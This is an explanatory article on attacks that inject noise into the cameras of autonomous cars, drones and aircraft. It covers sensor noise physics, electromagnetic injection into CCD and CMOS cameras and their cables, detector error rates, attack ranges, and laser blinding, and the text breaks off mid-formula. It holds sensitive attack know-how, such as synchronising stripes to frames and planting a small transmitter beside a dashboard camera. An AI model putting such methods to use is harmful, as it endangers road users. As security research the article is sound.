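# Noise injection into camera inputs as an attack on perception systems in autonomous vehicles and aircraft

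## How a camera turns light into data, and where noise can enter

Self-driving cars, drones and some aircraft use cameras to detect what is around them. A neural network identifies the objects in each image, and the software that steers the vehicle acts on the result. *Noise injection* is the deliberate addition of an unwanted signal to the camera's image at any point between the lens and the neural network. The signal may be light shone into the lens, a voltage that radio waves induce in the wiring, or data that malicious software writes into the image stream. In a *sensor-level attack*, the attacker has no access to the software and uses physical means to alter what the camera records or transmits.

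In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) survey 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones. They stress that a sensor error, such as a corrupted image, matters only if it persists through the later stages of the software and changes how the vehicle moves.

### One frame, from the scene to the steering

The lens focuses an image of the street onto a chip with millions of photodiodes. Each photodiode builds up electric charge in proportion to the light it receives. It measures only brightness, so manufacturers cover the chip with a mosaic of colour filters. In the usual mosaic, the *Bayer pattern*, every 2×2 block has one red, two green and one blue filter, so each pixel measures only one of the three colours.

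Many chips also have a strip of pixels under an opaque cover. These *optically black pixels* are otherwise identical to the rest (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*). Ideally they would read zero, but heat and the electronics produce a small value, which the camera uses to set the level that counts as black.

Most current cameras have CMOS sensors, which commonly use a *rolling shutter* that exposes and reads the image row by row. The rows are captured at slightly different times, so a disturbance shorter than a frame corrupts only some of them. While the chip reads out one row, the next is still collecting light, so the same disturbance can affect the two rows differently. The timing is more complicated in cameras that merge several successive exposures of different lengths (temporal HDR fusion).

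An analogue-to-digital converter turns each charge into a whole number. The resulting *raw data* travels over a cable or a circuit-board trace to a processor. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, recorded the traffic inside a test car whose front camera delivered frames of 1936 × 1216 pixels at one byte per pixel, uncompressed and still in Bayer form. Each frame was about 2.35 megabytes, and the camera sent it row by row in 263 data packets of four to five rows each.

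The *image signal processor* (ISP) turns these numbers into a finished picture. It begins with black-level correction, which *FreqAdapt* (2026) describes as removing the offset left by dark current. It then replaces defective pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours. *Demosaicing* computes a full colour for each pixel from the single-colour values around it. The ISP also reduces noise, adjusts white balance, converts between colour spaces and sharpens the image. The order of these steps varies. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) places noise reduction after demosaicing, while *RAW-Adapter* (2025) places it before.

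All these steps act on an injected signal as well as on the real one. Replacing defective pixels often removes an isolated bright dot but can do little about a corrupted row, where the neighbouring pixels are wrong too. Demosaicing spreads errors. Its simplest version averages the nearest pixels of the same colour, so one false red value alters the red channel throughout a 3×3 block. White balance multiplies each colour channel by its own gain (*Dark-ISP*, 2025), so it scales any error in that channel by the same factor. Sharpening amplifies fine detail, including fine-grained noise. Engineers did not design every step for machine vision, and *RAW-Adapter* omits several conventional ones because they serve the look of the picture more than the performance of a vision network.

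The finished image goes to an *object detector*, a network that outputs boxes, class labels and confidence scores for the objects it finds. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame into objects with a position and a speed. A prediction module extrapolates their paths, a planner chooses the vehicle's own path, and controllers turn the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Many vehicles also combine the camera's results with those of lidar, radar, inertial sensors or satellite navigation (*sensor fusion*). According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, cars, ground robots and drones share much the same architecture. Cars depend more on the tracker and predictor to cope with traffic, while drones depend more on inertial sensors to stay upright. A drone's innermost control loop may run 400 times a second, far faster than its camera delivers images.

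Some research vehicles do without most of this. The small robot cars in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) take 30 frames a second, keep the lower half of each, shrink it to 224 × 224 pixels and feed it to a network that outputs only the two coordinates of a target point on the road. The horizontal coordinate sets the steering and the vertical one influences the speed. The cars have no other kind of sensor to check the camera against, and little besides limits on how far and how fast the motors may respond keeps a bad frame from affecting the wheels. Researchers can learn a good deal about the network from such platforms, but less about production cars.

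### The noise that is always there

No camera needs an attacker to be noisy. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that should collect $N$ electrons on average will collect a few more or a few less each time; this is *photon shot noise*, and its variance equals $N$. Heat frees electrons in the photodiode even in darkness. This *dark current* grows with temperature and exposure time, and it fluctuates in the same way, with a variance equal to its average $D$. The readout circuit adds voltage fluctuations of its own, the *read noise* $\sigma_r$, which do not depend on the light. Since the three are independent, their variances add:

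$$\sigma^2 = N + D + \sigma_r^2$$

Yang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Spatially-Varying Gain and Binning*, use a more detailed version that separates read noise added before the amplifier from read noise added after it. They drop $D$ because dark current is negligible at exposures up to several hundred milliseconds.

Dark pixels have less noise than bright ones, but the noise is a larger fraction of their signal, which is why night images look grainy. In an illustrative case, two pixels each have a dark current of 10 electrons and a read noise of 5 electrons. The first receives light from a sunlit wall and collects 10,000 electrons. Its variance is 10,000 + 10 + 25 = 10,035, so its noise is about 100 electrons, or 1% of the signal. The second receives light from an unlit road and collects 100 electrons. Its variance is 100 + 10 + 25 = 135, so its noise is 11.6 electrons, or almost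 12% of the signal.

Averaging pixels reduces noise but makes the image less sharp. The mean of 16 such dark pixels has 2.9 electrons of noise, a quarter of what a single pixel has, because independent errors partly cancel. Much noise reduction relies on this effect.

Now suppose that someone adds the equivalent of 50 electrons to all 16 pixels. The average is then off by the full 50, about 17 times the random noise that remains. Injected noise can be *correlated* like this across a patch, a row or several rows, and a filter that relies on the noise being independent between pixels cannot remove it. Correlation alone does not prove an attack, though. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) lists row noise, an offset shared by all pixels in a row, as one of the four ordinary components of sensor noise, along with shot noise, read noise and the converter's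 rounding error.

Injected noise also differs from ordinary noise in strength. In their work on detection, Zhang and colleagues recorded covered pixels with and without radio interference. The standard deviation of pixel values within an image averaged 1.5 without interference and 40.4 with it, in the sensor's own digital units. The median rose only from 16.1 to 18.3, but the average maximum rose from about 50 to 680, so most pixels stayed close to normal while a minority changed drastically. The results varied enormously between recordings, and the antenna was within centimetres of the camera; at 20 centimetres the effect had disappeared. The figures therefore show how different injected noise can look, but not what an attacker could achieve from the roadside.

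Finally, an attacker with a transmitter or a lamp can wait until a crossing is busy before adding noise, whereas shot noise is the same whether the crossing is busy or empty.

Factors other than electronic noise also degrade camera images. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* classifies 30 factors that degrade automotive images, including obstructions and windscreen distortion. When its experiments combined those two, the loss in detection performance was not the sum of the separate losses. Attackers will often inject noise into images already degraded by dirt, glass or darkness, so a test on clean images may misjudge its effect.

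### Three ways in, and the access each requires

Where the unwanted signal enters determines what the attacker needs and which defences might work. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019), the source of much of the vocabulary, defines *out-of-band signal injection* as the hostile manipulation of an interface not intended for communication, so that the digitised value no longer matches the physical quantity. Without touching the device, the attacker uses a signal the sensor should not respond to, such as infrared light on a visible-light camera or radio waves on a circuit without an antenna.

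Earlier researchers divided signal injection into regular-channel attacks (through the quantity the sensor measures), transmission-channel attacks (through the connection behind the sensor) and side-channel attacks (through another physical stimulus). Giechaskiel and Rasmussen rejected this scheme, partly because it mostly repeats the distinction between light, radio and sound, and partly because "side channel" already has another meaning in security.

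Their category is narrower than noise injection because it excludes two routes an attacker might use. It leaves out visible light, because a camera is supposed to record visible light, and tampering with a digital link, on the grounds that cryptography can protect such links.

| Entry point | Means | Access the attacker needs | Out-of-band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or before the photodiode | Light, heat, sound that moves the optics | Line of sight for light; closeness for heat and sound; no contact | Infrared, ultraviolet, and sound: yes. Visible light: no |
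| Analogue circuits and cable | Radio waves, or interference through a shared power line | Closeness, or a connection to the same supply; no software access | Yes |
| Digital stream | Altered pixel values in the data | A foothold in the vehicle's software or network, or a tap on the camera cable | No |

Noise can enter at or before the photodiode through light, sound or heat. An attacker using light needs only a clear view of the lens, and *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes pointing a laser at the camera as one of the most basic attacks. The sensor records the attacker's visible light as it would any other light. Sound shakes the optics, or the motion sensors that steer them, during the exposure. Heat adds dark current, but modest warming has little effect on its own. When Zhang and colleagues varied a sensor's temperature between 14 and 50 °C without interference,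 the values of its covered pixels barely changed.

Noise injection does not include changes to the scene itself. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, projected false lane lines onto the track in front of their robot cars. Such lines mislead the vehicle, but the image accurately records what was on the ground. The same is true of a sticker on a road sign.

**The analogue circuits and the cable.** Wires and circuit-board traces act as antennas, so radio waves induce voltages in them. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) explains that the sensor cannot distinguish charge produced by light from charge induced by interference. That work dealt with CCD sensors, an older type in which the charge travels a long way across the chip, and where attackers have drawn patterns almost pixel by pixel. Attackers have coarser control over CMOS sensors. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic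 Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) describes purple stripes as the typical result, and these can still mislead a vision network.

The pixel values on a CMOS camera's cable are usually already digital, so interference there corrupts bits. Many receivers then discard the damaged row, which leaves coloured stripes. Radio waves pass through many obstacles, so the attacker needs no line of sight. Zhang and colleagues assume an adversary who has commercially available radio equipment and knows the camera's data protocol, but cannot open the device or change its hardware, firmware or software. An attacker can also send interference by wire if they can reach a power line that the target shares.

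Encryption does not protect these two entry points, at least where the signal is still analogue. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen observe that modern cryptography can secure the exchange between two digital devices, but there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself or the analogue connection behind it. If a camera signed every frame, a disturbed frame would still carry a valid signature. Integrating the components on one chip does not solve the problem either, since acoustic attacks have worked on motion sensors that output only digital data.

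Tampering with the digital video stream requires a break-in, and is no longer a sensor-level attack. Peri and Wool suppose that an attacker has taken over one of the car's control units through a software flaw and can reach the Ethernet network that carries the video. This requires no physical access or roadside equipment, but it does require that the video travels without cryptographic protection, which they also assume. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) had already reported that camera traffic went unencrypted because of its volume and the delay that encryption would add, though the attacker in that work used a physical tap on the camera's own cable.

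Nguyen and colleagues assume an even stronger attacker, one with full knowledge of the network and control over the data passing between the camera, the model and the motors. This attacker can add random noise of any strength, blur the frame or replace it with a synthetic one.

An attacker with such access might choose noise because a noisy picture may look like the result of a camera fault, even though a forged stop sign or an optimised perturbation (a digital adversarial example) would seem to offer more control. Timing is another possible reason. In Peri and Wool's scenario, the attacker cannot capture the current frame, edit it and forward it before the deadline, and has to work from the previous one. This constraint hardly affects random noise, which does not depend on what the frame contains.

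### How to count a detector's errors

A disturbed image can make an object detector fail in four ways. The detector may output no box for a real object (a *missed* detection, or false negative) or a box where there is nothing (a *false* detection, or false positive). It may also find the object but give it the wrong label (*misclassified*) or put the box in the wrong place (*misplaced*). According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, camera attacks have produced all four failures, along with slower processing and errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own position.

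To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with reference boxes. A detection counts as correct if the label matches and the boxes overlap enough, commonly meaning that the shared area is at least half of the total area they cover. *Precision* is the fraction of the detector's boxes that are correct, and *recall* is the fraction of real objects that it finds. If a street has ten cars and the detector outputs eight boxes, six of them correct, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. Lowering the threshold for the confidence score normally raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class of object, and *mean average precision* (mAP) is the mean over all classes, which is 100% for a perfect detector.

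mAP is a crude measure of danger because it gives a parked car in the distance the same weight as one that brakes directly ahead. It also scores images one at a time, while a vehicle acts on tracked objects. A tracker can bridge a single frame in which the detector misses a car, but it can also keep tracking a false object through frames in which the detector does not output it. The survey by Zhang and colleagues therefore also grades attacks by continuity. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most a middle grade for the detector's error, but it can get the highest grade once the error has passed through the tracker.

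## Electromagnetic interference with the sensor and its cable

Since at least 2012, owners of iPhones, Google Pixel phones and Raspberry Pi boards have posted pictures with purple bands across them. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) traced such bands to electromagnetic interference with the link between the image sensor and the processor, then produced them on purpose. Their attack is an example of *electromagnetic signal injection*, which uses radio-frequency energy to induce false voltages in a camera's circuits or cable.

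Researchers have used electromagnetic interference to inject recognisable cars and people into images from CCD cameras. With CMOS cameras, which have almost entirely replaced CCDs in vehicles, they have so far produced coloured bands and noise. In nearly all of these experiments, the antenna was within a few centimetres of the camera.

### Cables and circuit traces as antennas

A changing magnetic field drives a current around any conducting loop it passes through, and a changing electric field pushes charge along any wire parallel to it. Radio antennas are shaped to maximize these effects, but the effects also occur in the ribbon cable between a sensor and its processor and in the copper traces on a circuit board. The induced voltage adds to the voltage that carries the image.

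How much energy the sensor and its cable pick up depends on frequency. Each conductor, together with the components at its ends, resonates at certain frequencies, where the incoming energy builds up. Much less energy gets in at other frequencies. The resonant frequencies depend on the circuit's layout, so they are hard to calculate and differ from model to model. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic found in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* that one of their cameras responded over a wide range of frequencies and the other only within a narrow one. Cable length also matters, but a longer cable does not always pick up more. In their 2026 laboratory study of covered pixels, Zhang and colleagues tried cables between 16 and 100 centimetres long and measured the weakest disturbance with the longest.

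Orientation matters because the field has a direction. When Zhang and colleagues turned their antenna relative to the cable, the disturbance fell to a minimum at an intermediate angle and then rose again. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GhostShot*, moved an antenna around a CCD camera and also saw the effect rise and fall with the angle. Orientation can outweigh distance. Köhler and colleagues recorded more noise at 20 centimetres than at 10, which they attributed to a slightly different alignment.

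Far from an antenna, the power that reaches a given area falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the power. The decline is steeper in the *near field*, within roughly a sixth of a wavelength, where the fields of a small antenna fall with about the cube of the distance. Many of these experiments used wavelengths of several metres and distances of a few centimetres, deep in the near field, so their results are a poor guide to what the same transmitter could do from across a road.

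### Wrong values or missing rows

The consequence of an induced voltage depends on whether the signal it meets is still analogue or already digital.

In an analogue signal the voltage itself is the brightness, so any addition makes the pixel wrong. Köhler and colleagues describe a pixel's final brightness $Y$ as

$$Y = \alpha(C_l + C_m)$$

where $C_l$ is the charge that light produced, $C_m$ the charge that the interference added, and $\alpha$ the gain of the amplifier. With a gain of 4, a true signal of 20 and an injected signal of 10, the camera outputs 120 where it should output 80. The amplifier magnifies both parts alike.

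CCD sensors are especially exposed to electromagnetic interference. The charge from each pixel passes through a series of shift registers to a single amplifier at the edge of the chip, and interference can enter anywhere along this path. The pixels also arrive one after another, so a signal that changes fast enough can alter one pixel without altering the next. A CMOS sensor amplifies the charge within each pixel, which leaves far less unamplified signal to disturb, but interference can still affect it. Zhang and colleagues saw both coloured stripes and stray bright dots in images from CMOS sensors, and attribute the dots to corrupted pixel values.

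A small disturbance on a CMOS camera's digital cable has no effect, because the receiver only has to tell a 0 from a 1. The standard link also sends each bit over a pair of wires and reads the voltage difference between them, so interference that raises both wires equally doesn't change the signal. Jiang and colleagues measured the wires with an oscilloscope and found that the interference affected them unequally. If one wire gains 90 millivolts and the other 60, for example, the difference changes by 30 millivolts, and a large enough change flips bits. The researchers also held the probe that emitted the interference over the sensor, the cable and the processor board in turn, shielding the other two each time. Stripes appeared in the image only when the probe was over the cable.

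Each row of the image travels as a packet with a checksum, a number computed from its contents, which lets the receiver recognise a damaged row. On the Raspberry Pi, the small computer that Jiang and colleagues studied most closely, the receiver discards a damaged row and puts the next intact row in its place in memory, so all later rows move up. The engineers who wrote the driver confirmed this, and it is consistent with the recorded data. In one case, a raw file recorded under attack held 380,928 bytes instead of 384,000. The processor's log also filled with error messages during the attack.

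The checksum keeps false pixel values out of the picture, but closing the gap left by missing rows causes harm. One effect appears at the bottom of the frame, where the rows run out early and memory still holds the last rows of an earlier frame. A few missing rows will go unnoticed, but if many are missing, the picture visibly combines two different moments. Interference can also destroy the short packet that marks the end of a frame, in which case rows from the next frame fill the space.

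### How one missing row turns grey into purple

Losing a row also corrupts the image's colours. In a Bayer pattern, rows of alternating red and green pixels are interleaved with rows of alternating green and blue ones. The raw data contain no colour labels, so the processor determines each value's colour only from its position. After a lost row, every position is off by one row, and the processor assigns the wrong colours.

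Suppose that the camera is looking at a grey wall. The filters do not pass equal amounts of light, so the raw values are unequal: 50 for red, 100 for green and 60 for blue. White balance corrects this by multiplying red by 2, green by 1 and blue by 1.67, which gives about (100, 100, 100), a neutral grey. Once a row has gone missing, the four positions of each 2×2 block receive the wrong values:

| Position in the block | Value that belongs there | Value after one lost row |
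|---|---|---|
| Red | 50 (red) | 100 (green) |
| Green, next to red | 100 (green) | 60 (blue) |
| Green, next to blue | 100 (green) | 50 (red) |
| Blue | 60 (blue) | 100 (green) |

Demosaicing now uses 100 for red, 55 (the average of 60 and 50) for green, and 100 for blue. White balance multiplies these by the usual gains, giving (200, 55, 167), so the grey wall appears purple.

The colours are wrong in every row below the missing one until a second row is lost. The rows after that are shifted up by two, which is one full period of the pattern, so their colours are correct again. The result is a purple stripe that begins at the first lost row and ends at the second. In general, losing consecutive rows switches the colours below them only when the number lost is odd. *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) adds that more losses at separate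 places in the frame cause more stripes.

The interference has to damage only two rows to recolour the hundreds of undamaged rows between them. Because the colour change affects whole rows, the stripes span the full width of the picture and have sharp horizontal edges, which makes them conspicuous to anyone who looks at it.

When Jiang and colleagues simulated the fault on a photographer's colour chart, green patches became purple and red ones became green. Grey patches stayed grey, which seems to conflict with the example of the wall. The researchers explain that grey has the same value in all three channels, so swapping them changes nothing. This is true of a finished picture, but in the camera the swap happens before white balance, when the values for grey still differ, so real stripes also tint grey roads and buildings.

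### CCD cameras: drawing into the picture

Köhler and colleagues published the first attack of this kind on CCD sensors in 2021. They tested an industrial camera and an analogue surveillance camera, one at a time, in a dark, shielded box with an antenna 3 centimetres away. They measured the disturbance by structural similarity, which is 1 when two images are identical. It fell below 0.4 for both cameras at the most effective frequency. The attack accounts for only part of this drop, because the scores stayed below 0.8 even at frequencies that had no effect. The cameras had turned up their gain in the dark and amplified their own noise. No interference appeared in the recording when the camera was switched off, which rules out the equipment connected to the camera's output as the point of entry.

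The researchers then injected an image of a conference banner into a black frame, clearly enough for Google's image-recognition service to read the text. The conditions were ideal, with a dark scene, a very close antenna and a high gain setting. An attacker who cannot see the camera's output cannot synchronise with it, so the injected picture lands at an arbitrary place in the frame or splits across two frames, and its colours are wrong. For their practical case, they therefore chose a less demanding target, a barcode scanner, which fails when added brightness reduces the contrast between dark and light bars.

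In their model, interference can only make a pixel brighter. Ren and colleagues showed in *GhostShot* that it can also make a pixel darker, and that an attacker can control colour as well. Both effects are possible because the camera's converter measures the voltage once per pixel, and so samples the injected wave at a single point each time. If every sample falls on a crest, the picture brightens evenly, and if every sample falls on a trough, it darkens. If the samples alternate between crests and troughs, neighbouring pixels receive opposite errors. Neighbours in a Bayer row have different colours, so one colour gains strength and the other loses it. The attacker builds up shapes from these errors by varying the wave while the camera reads out the frame.

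Ren and colleagues tested 15 commercial cameras in their original metal cases, and all 15 were vulnerable. They could raise the image brightness of the nine analogue cameras by 114 to 156 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, and lower it by 87 to 138. The six digital cameras were less susceptible, with increases of 41 to 103 levels and decreases of 34 to 88, and five of them allowed only coloured patterns. The researchers could produce any hue on every camera, but they had little control over how pale or intense it was. They could not brighten areas that were already white or darken areas that were already black.

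To test the effect on vision networks, the researchers pointed one of the analogue cameras at a monitor and set the antenna 7 centimetres away. In the fire-detection test, each of two datasets supplied 100 pictures with fire and 100 without. The attack added flames to the pictures without fire and covered the real fires with stripes. Two detection networks classified 77% to 83% of the pictures correctly before the attack and 15% to 21% during it, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Random noise could hardly push accuracy so far below 50%, which requires a disturbance designed to produce the opposite answer for each picture. The accuracy of a network that detects cancer in tissue images fell less, from 66% to 40%.

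In the test closest to driving, Ren and colleagues injected the image of a car or a person into each of 60 dark backgrounds meant to resemble night vision. Three object detectors (YOLOv4, YOLOv7 and Mask R-CNN) reported the false car in 96.7% to 100% of cases and the false person in all of them. These detectors all date from before 2025, but a newer one would not necessarily do better, because a detector that finds real cars more reliably may also find a well-drawn false car more reliably.

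None of this applies to the usual camera in a car, which has a CMOS sensor. Ren and colleagues report that they have not seen a similar phenomenon in CMOS cameras. CCDs are still used in microscopes, industrial inspection, older surveillance systems and some military equipment, and Köhler and colleagues mention cheap drones with analogue cameras. The attack is a serious possibility against those devices at close range.

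### CMOS cameras: stripes, rainbows and moving lines

Köhler and colleagues also ran their test on two CMOS cameras (a webcam and a surveillance dome) and could not disturb either. However, they transmitted only about a tenth of a watt and did not rule out other attacks on CMOS sensors. Two years later, *GlitchHiker* showed that interference through the cable could disrupt CMOS cameras.

Jiang and colleagues produced stripes on all eight CMOS cameras they tested: three development kits with exposed boards, two dashboard cameras, a home surveillance camera, a door-access camera and a smartphone. The last five were in their sealed cases. A camera's data cable emits a weak field as it transmits, and the researchers used this field to tell when a frame began. They could then choose the height, width and number of the stripes.

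To measure the effect on object detection, they displayed 100 road scenes on a monitor, filmed them with three of the cameras while injecting a single stripe, and passed the results to four detectors. They counted an attack as successful if at least one object vanished, appeared or changed its label. The attack succeeded in 82.7% of attempts against YOLOv3, 85.7% against YOLOv4, 93.4% against YOLOv5 and 98.5% against Faster R-CNN. Averaged over the detectors, objects vanished in 77.2% of attempts, false ones appeared in 60.0%, and labels changed in 27.8%. In a further test, injecting ten stripes instead of one raised the success rate only from 93.1% to 97.3%.

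These percentages may overstate the attack's effect, because losing one object in a street scene of twenty counts as much as losing all of them. A single stripe also changes something in most pictures, which leaves the success rate little room to rise and may explain why ten stripes made so little difference. All four detectors date from 2020 or earlier, so the figures are out of date for current networks, but the fault in the camera link does not depend on the network.

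The stripes are otherwise untargeted, but in a separate trial Jiang and colleagues simulated many stripes in software, searched for one that would cause a particular error, and reproduced it with the transmitter. This made Faster R-CNN miss a chosen truck and identify a traffic light as a stop sign. The attack sometimes failed because of small colour differences between the simulation and the camera, and an attacker on the road would also need the camera's live output. Later researchers have mostly used simulated stripes, which let them test many networks without a transmitter. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) extends these tests to object trackers.

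*Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* reported a different kind of damage in 2025. The researchers placed an antenna about 5 centimetres from the cable of one CMOS sensor and produced semi-transparent bands of red, green and blue over the whole picture. No rows were missing, so the explanation for purple stripes does not apply. They infer from the pictures that the signal is highly likely to act directly on the sensor's pixels, but they leave the physical mechanism to future work. If they are right, a checksum on the cable would not catch the damage.

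This work used better measures than a success rate. The researchers filmed 93 street scenes from a screen, with and without interference, labelled the objects by hand, and ran six detectors on the footage. For mean average precision (mAP), they used the common requirement that a detected box overlap the labelled box by at least half.

| Detector | Recall without attack | Recall with attack | mAP without attack | mAP with attack |
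|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5nu | 71.9% | 51.3% | 77.5% | 63.2% |
| YOLOv8n | 75.0% | 55.5% | 79.7% | 68.4% |
| YOLOv10n | 77.4% | 60.7% | 82.0% | 67.2% |
| YOLO11n | 70.9% | 55.0% | 77.4% | 64.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 74.2% | 73.5% | 83.2% | 79.3% |
| DETR | 74.5% | 70.2% | 72.4% | 65.7% |

The four YOLO networks missed many more objects under attack. False detections were a smaller problem, and the precision of YOLOv8n rose from 73.6% to 81.0%, presumably because it produced fewer low-confidence detections. The performance of Faster R-CNN and DETR fell much less. This may be due to their size rather than their design, since both are far larger than the YOLO versions tested, which are the smallest of their families.

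Faster R-CNN was the most robust detector in this test, although it had been the most fragile in *GlitchHiker*. The two studies used different disturbances and different measures. *GlitchHiker* counted an attack as successful if it changed at least one box, which is more likely when a detector outputs many boxes, as Faster R-CNN did in this test with a precision of only 50%. Its recall can stay almost constant despite such changes.

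The newest evidence comes from face recognition. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) held a wire coil within 3 centimetres of an unopened Samsung smartphone, which produced vertical lines that changed colour and drifted across the picture. They suspect that the interference disrupts the timing of the sensor's readout, but did not measure this inside the phone. The phone filmed photographs of 50 people on a laptop screen, and seven face-matching programs compared the frames.

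The paper counts five of the seven programs as vulnerable, but the evidence is strong for only two. At the strictest setting, a matcher built on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network that Meta released in 2025, failed to match 0.66% of the pairs without interference and 100% with it. A commercial program's failure rate went from 0% to 22%. The rates for three others rose by only about two percentage points, against a standard deviation of about 20, and at a looser setting one of them did slightly better under attack. The remaining two made no errors. The comparisons were between frames of the same clip, so they show how much the moving lines made a face differ from itself moments earlier, not how often a phone would reject its owner by comparison with a clean stored picture. The results matter for vehicles because the interference reached a current CMOS camera through an intact case and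 badly disturbed a recent general-purpose network.

### How far the interference reaches

Every one of these attacks took place at close quarters:

| Experiment | Sensor type | Antenna distance in the main tests | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köhler and colleagues | CCD | 3 cm | No substantial distortion beyond 50 cm |
| Ren and colleagues | CCD | 7 cm | Measured up to 60 cm on one camera, weakening with distance |
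| Jiang and colleagues | CMOS | At the camera's case | 1.5 to 8.2 cm; over 30 cm with a directional antenna |
| *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* | CMOS | About 5 cm | Not varied |
| Zhang and colleagues | CMOS | 5 cm | No visible stripes at 20 cm |
| Fitzsimmons and Czajka | CMOS | 0 to 3 cm | Not varied |

The attack in *GlitchHiker* had a maximum range of 1.5 to 7.5 centimetres on sealed cameras, and only 1.8 centimetres on the smartphone. The abstract gives a range of up to 30 centimetres for eight cameras in their original packages, but that distance comes from a test on an exposed camera module attached to a Raspberry Pi.

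As the antenna moves away, the false picture in a CCD camera fades gradually, whereas injection into a digital cable has something closer to a threshold. Jiang and colleagues found that wherever injection into the cable worked at all, it worked in more than 95% of attempts, and that a greater distance required a stronger signal.

Several of the researchers argue that more power or a better antenna would extend the range. In principle it would, but the power needed rises quickly with distance. Zhang and colleagues transmitted about 3 watts and saw no stripes at 20 centimetres. Even if the signal only just failed at that distance, by the inverse-square rule, reaching a camera 5 metres away with the same antenna would take 625 times the power, or nearly 1,900 watts. The true figure would be higher, because the first part of the path lies in the near field, where the signal falls off faster.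 A directional antenna would reduce the power needed. A transmitter as strong as 1,900 watts would probably disturb other electronics nearby, making it easier to notice, and Zhang and colleagues warn that excessive power can destroy the target circuit.

A short range is even more of a problem for an attacker beside a moving car. At 50 kilometres an hour, a camera that passes right next to a transmitter with a range of 20 centimetres is within range for about 29 milliseconds, or roughly one frame. A tracker can often compensate for a disruption that brief.

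An attacker can keep the transmitter within the 20-centimetre range limit while the car moves by attaching it to the camera. Jiang and colleagues stuck a battery-powered, Bluetooth-controlled device less than 15 centimetres long to the back of a dashboard camera. They suggest that someone could do this during a car wash or a service. When they ran Faster R-CNN on the recorded images, it missed some cars, detected a person and a train that were not there, and labelled one car as a boat.

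The demonstration shows that a small, cheap transmitter is strong enough at that distance, but it consists of selected examples, without a success rate. The dashboard camera was an accessory with no connection to the steering or the brakes, and the detector was the researchers' own. None of the six experiments in the table used a carmaker's driving camera, so they did not measure how well such a camera's housing and cable keep out interference. Zhang and colleagues point out that passing the usual immunity tests would not show that a camera can resist an attack, because those tests address accidental interference. An attacker would also need a few undisturbed minutes inside the car, and the device would have to stay unnoticed next to the camera until the attack.

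## Light and heat aimed at the camera

Radio transmitters have so far had to be within centimetres of a camera to disturb it. Light works from much further away because the lens collects it and concentrates it on the sensor. In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) aimed a laser at a moving vehicle's camera from more than 40 metres away and could change the colour that a recognition system assigned to a traffic light. However, the attacker needs a clear view of the lens, and most light-based attacks weaken as the surroundings get brighter.

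### Too much light

A photodiode can hold only a limited amount of charge. Once it is full, it gives the same value however much more light arrives. Suppose the limit is 10,000 electrons, and during one exposure a pedestrian's coat produces 3,000 electrons per pixel and the wall behind it 6,000. A lamp that adds 3,000 to every pixel raises these values to 6,000 and 9,000. The picture looks washed out, but the difference between coat and wall is still 3,000, and software could subtract the excess. A lamp that adds 8,000 fills both pixels to the limit. The coat and the wall then look identical, and no later processing can separate them. This effect is called *saturation*, and researchers call an attack that relies on it *blinding*.

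Petit and colleagues reported some of the earliest tests on an automotive camera in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015). They blinded a driver-assistance camera in the laboratory with ordinary light sources. They also considered how an attacker could exploit the camera's automatic exposure, which sets the exposure time of each frame from the brightness of earlier ones. When a lamp comes on, the camera shortens its exposure, and everything the lamp does not light becomes darker in the image. When the lamp goes off, the exposure is still too short. If the camera had cut the exposure time to a quarter, a road that normally produces 2,000 electrons per pixel would produce 500 until the exposure recovered. An attacker who keeps switching the lamp on and off may prevent the exposure from settling.

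A strong light also scatters inside the lens and reflects between its glass surfaces. The scattered light covers part of the picture with a bright haze, and the reflections create bright spots, called *ghosts*, away from the source.

Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) point out in *They See Me Rollin'* that blinding a camera with light in bright surroundings wipes out only one area of the image, and that the effect fades quickly outside that area. There the light leaves only a colour tint, which has little effect on object detectors because they rely mostly on fine detail such as edges.

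Blinding is also easy to notice because it disrupts the usual similarity between consecutive video frames. When Köhler and colleagues simulated blinding on driving videos, simple measures of the difference between two frames separated blinded frames from normal ones almost perfectly.

Yan and colleagues found that a red laser below the saturation point still tints the whole picture, because it raises the red values much more than the green and blue ones. Laser light on one part of the picture can also make the automatic white balance change the colours of the rest, although this effect was mild. To change one object without affecting its surroundings, an attacker must confine the light to part of the image. The attacker can do this by timing the laser, but not by aiming it more precisely, because the beam has usually spread over the whole lens by the time it arrives.

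### Flickering light and the rolling shutter

A rolling shutter exposes the rows of an image one after another, so a brief flash reaches only the rows collecting light at that moment and leaves a bright horizontal stripe. LED lamps that flicker too fast for people to notice cause similar bands by accident.

The height of the stripe depends on three durations. If each row collects light for a time $t_{\text{exp}}$, the flash lasts $t_{\text{on}}$, and the delay between one row and the next is $\Delta t$, the number of affected rows is roughly

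$$N \approx \frac{t_{\text{exp}} + t_{\text{on}}}{\Delta t}$$

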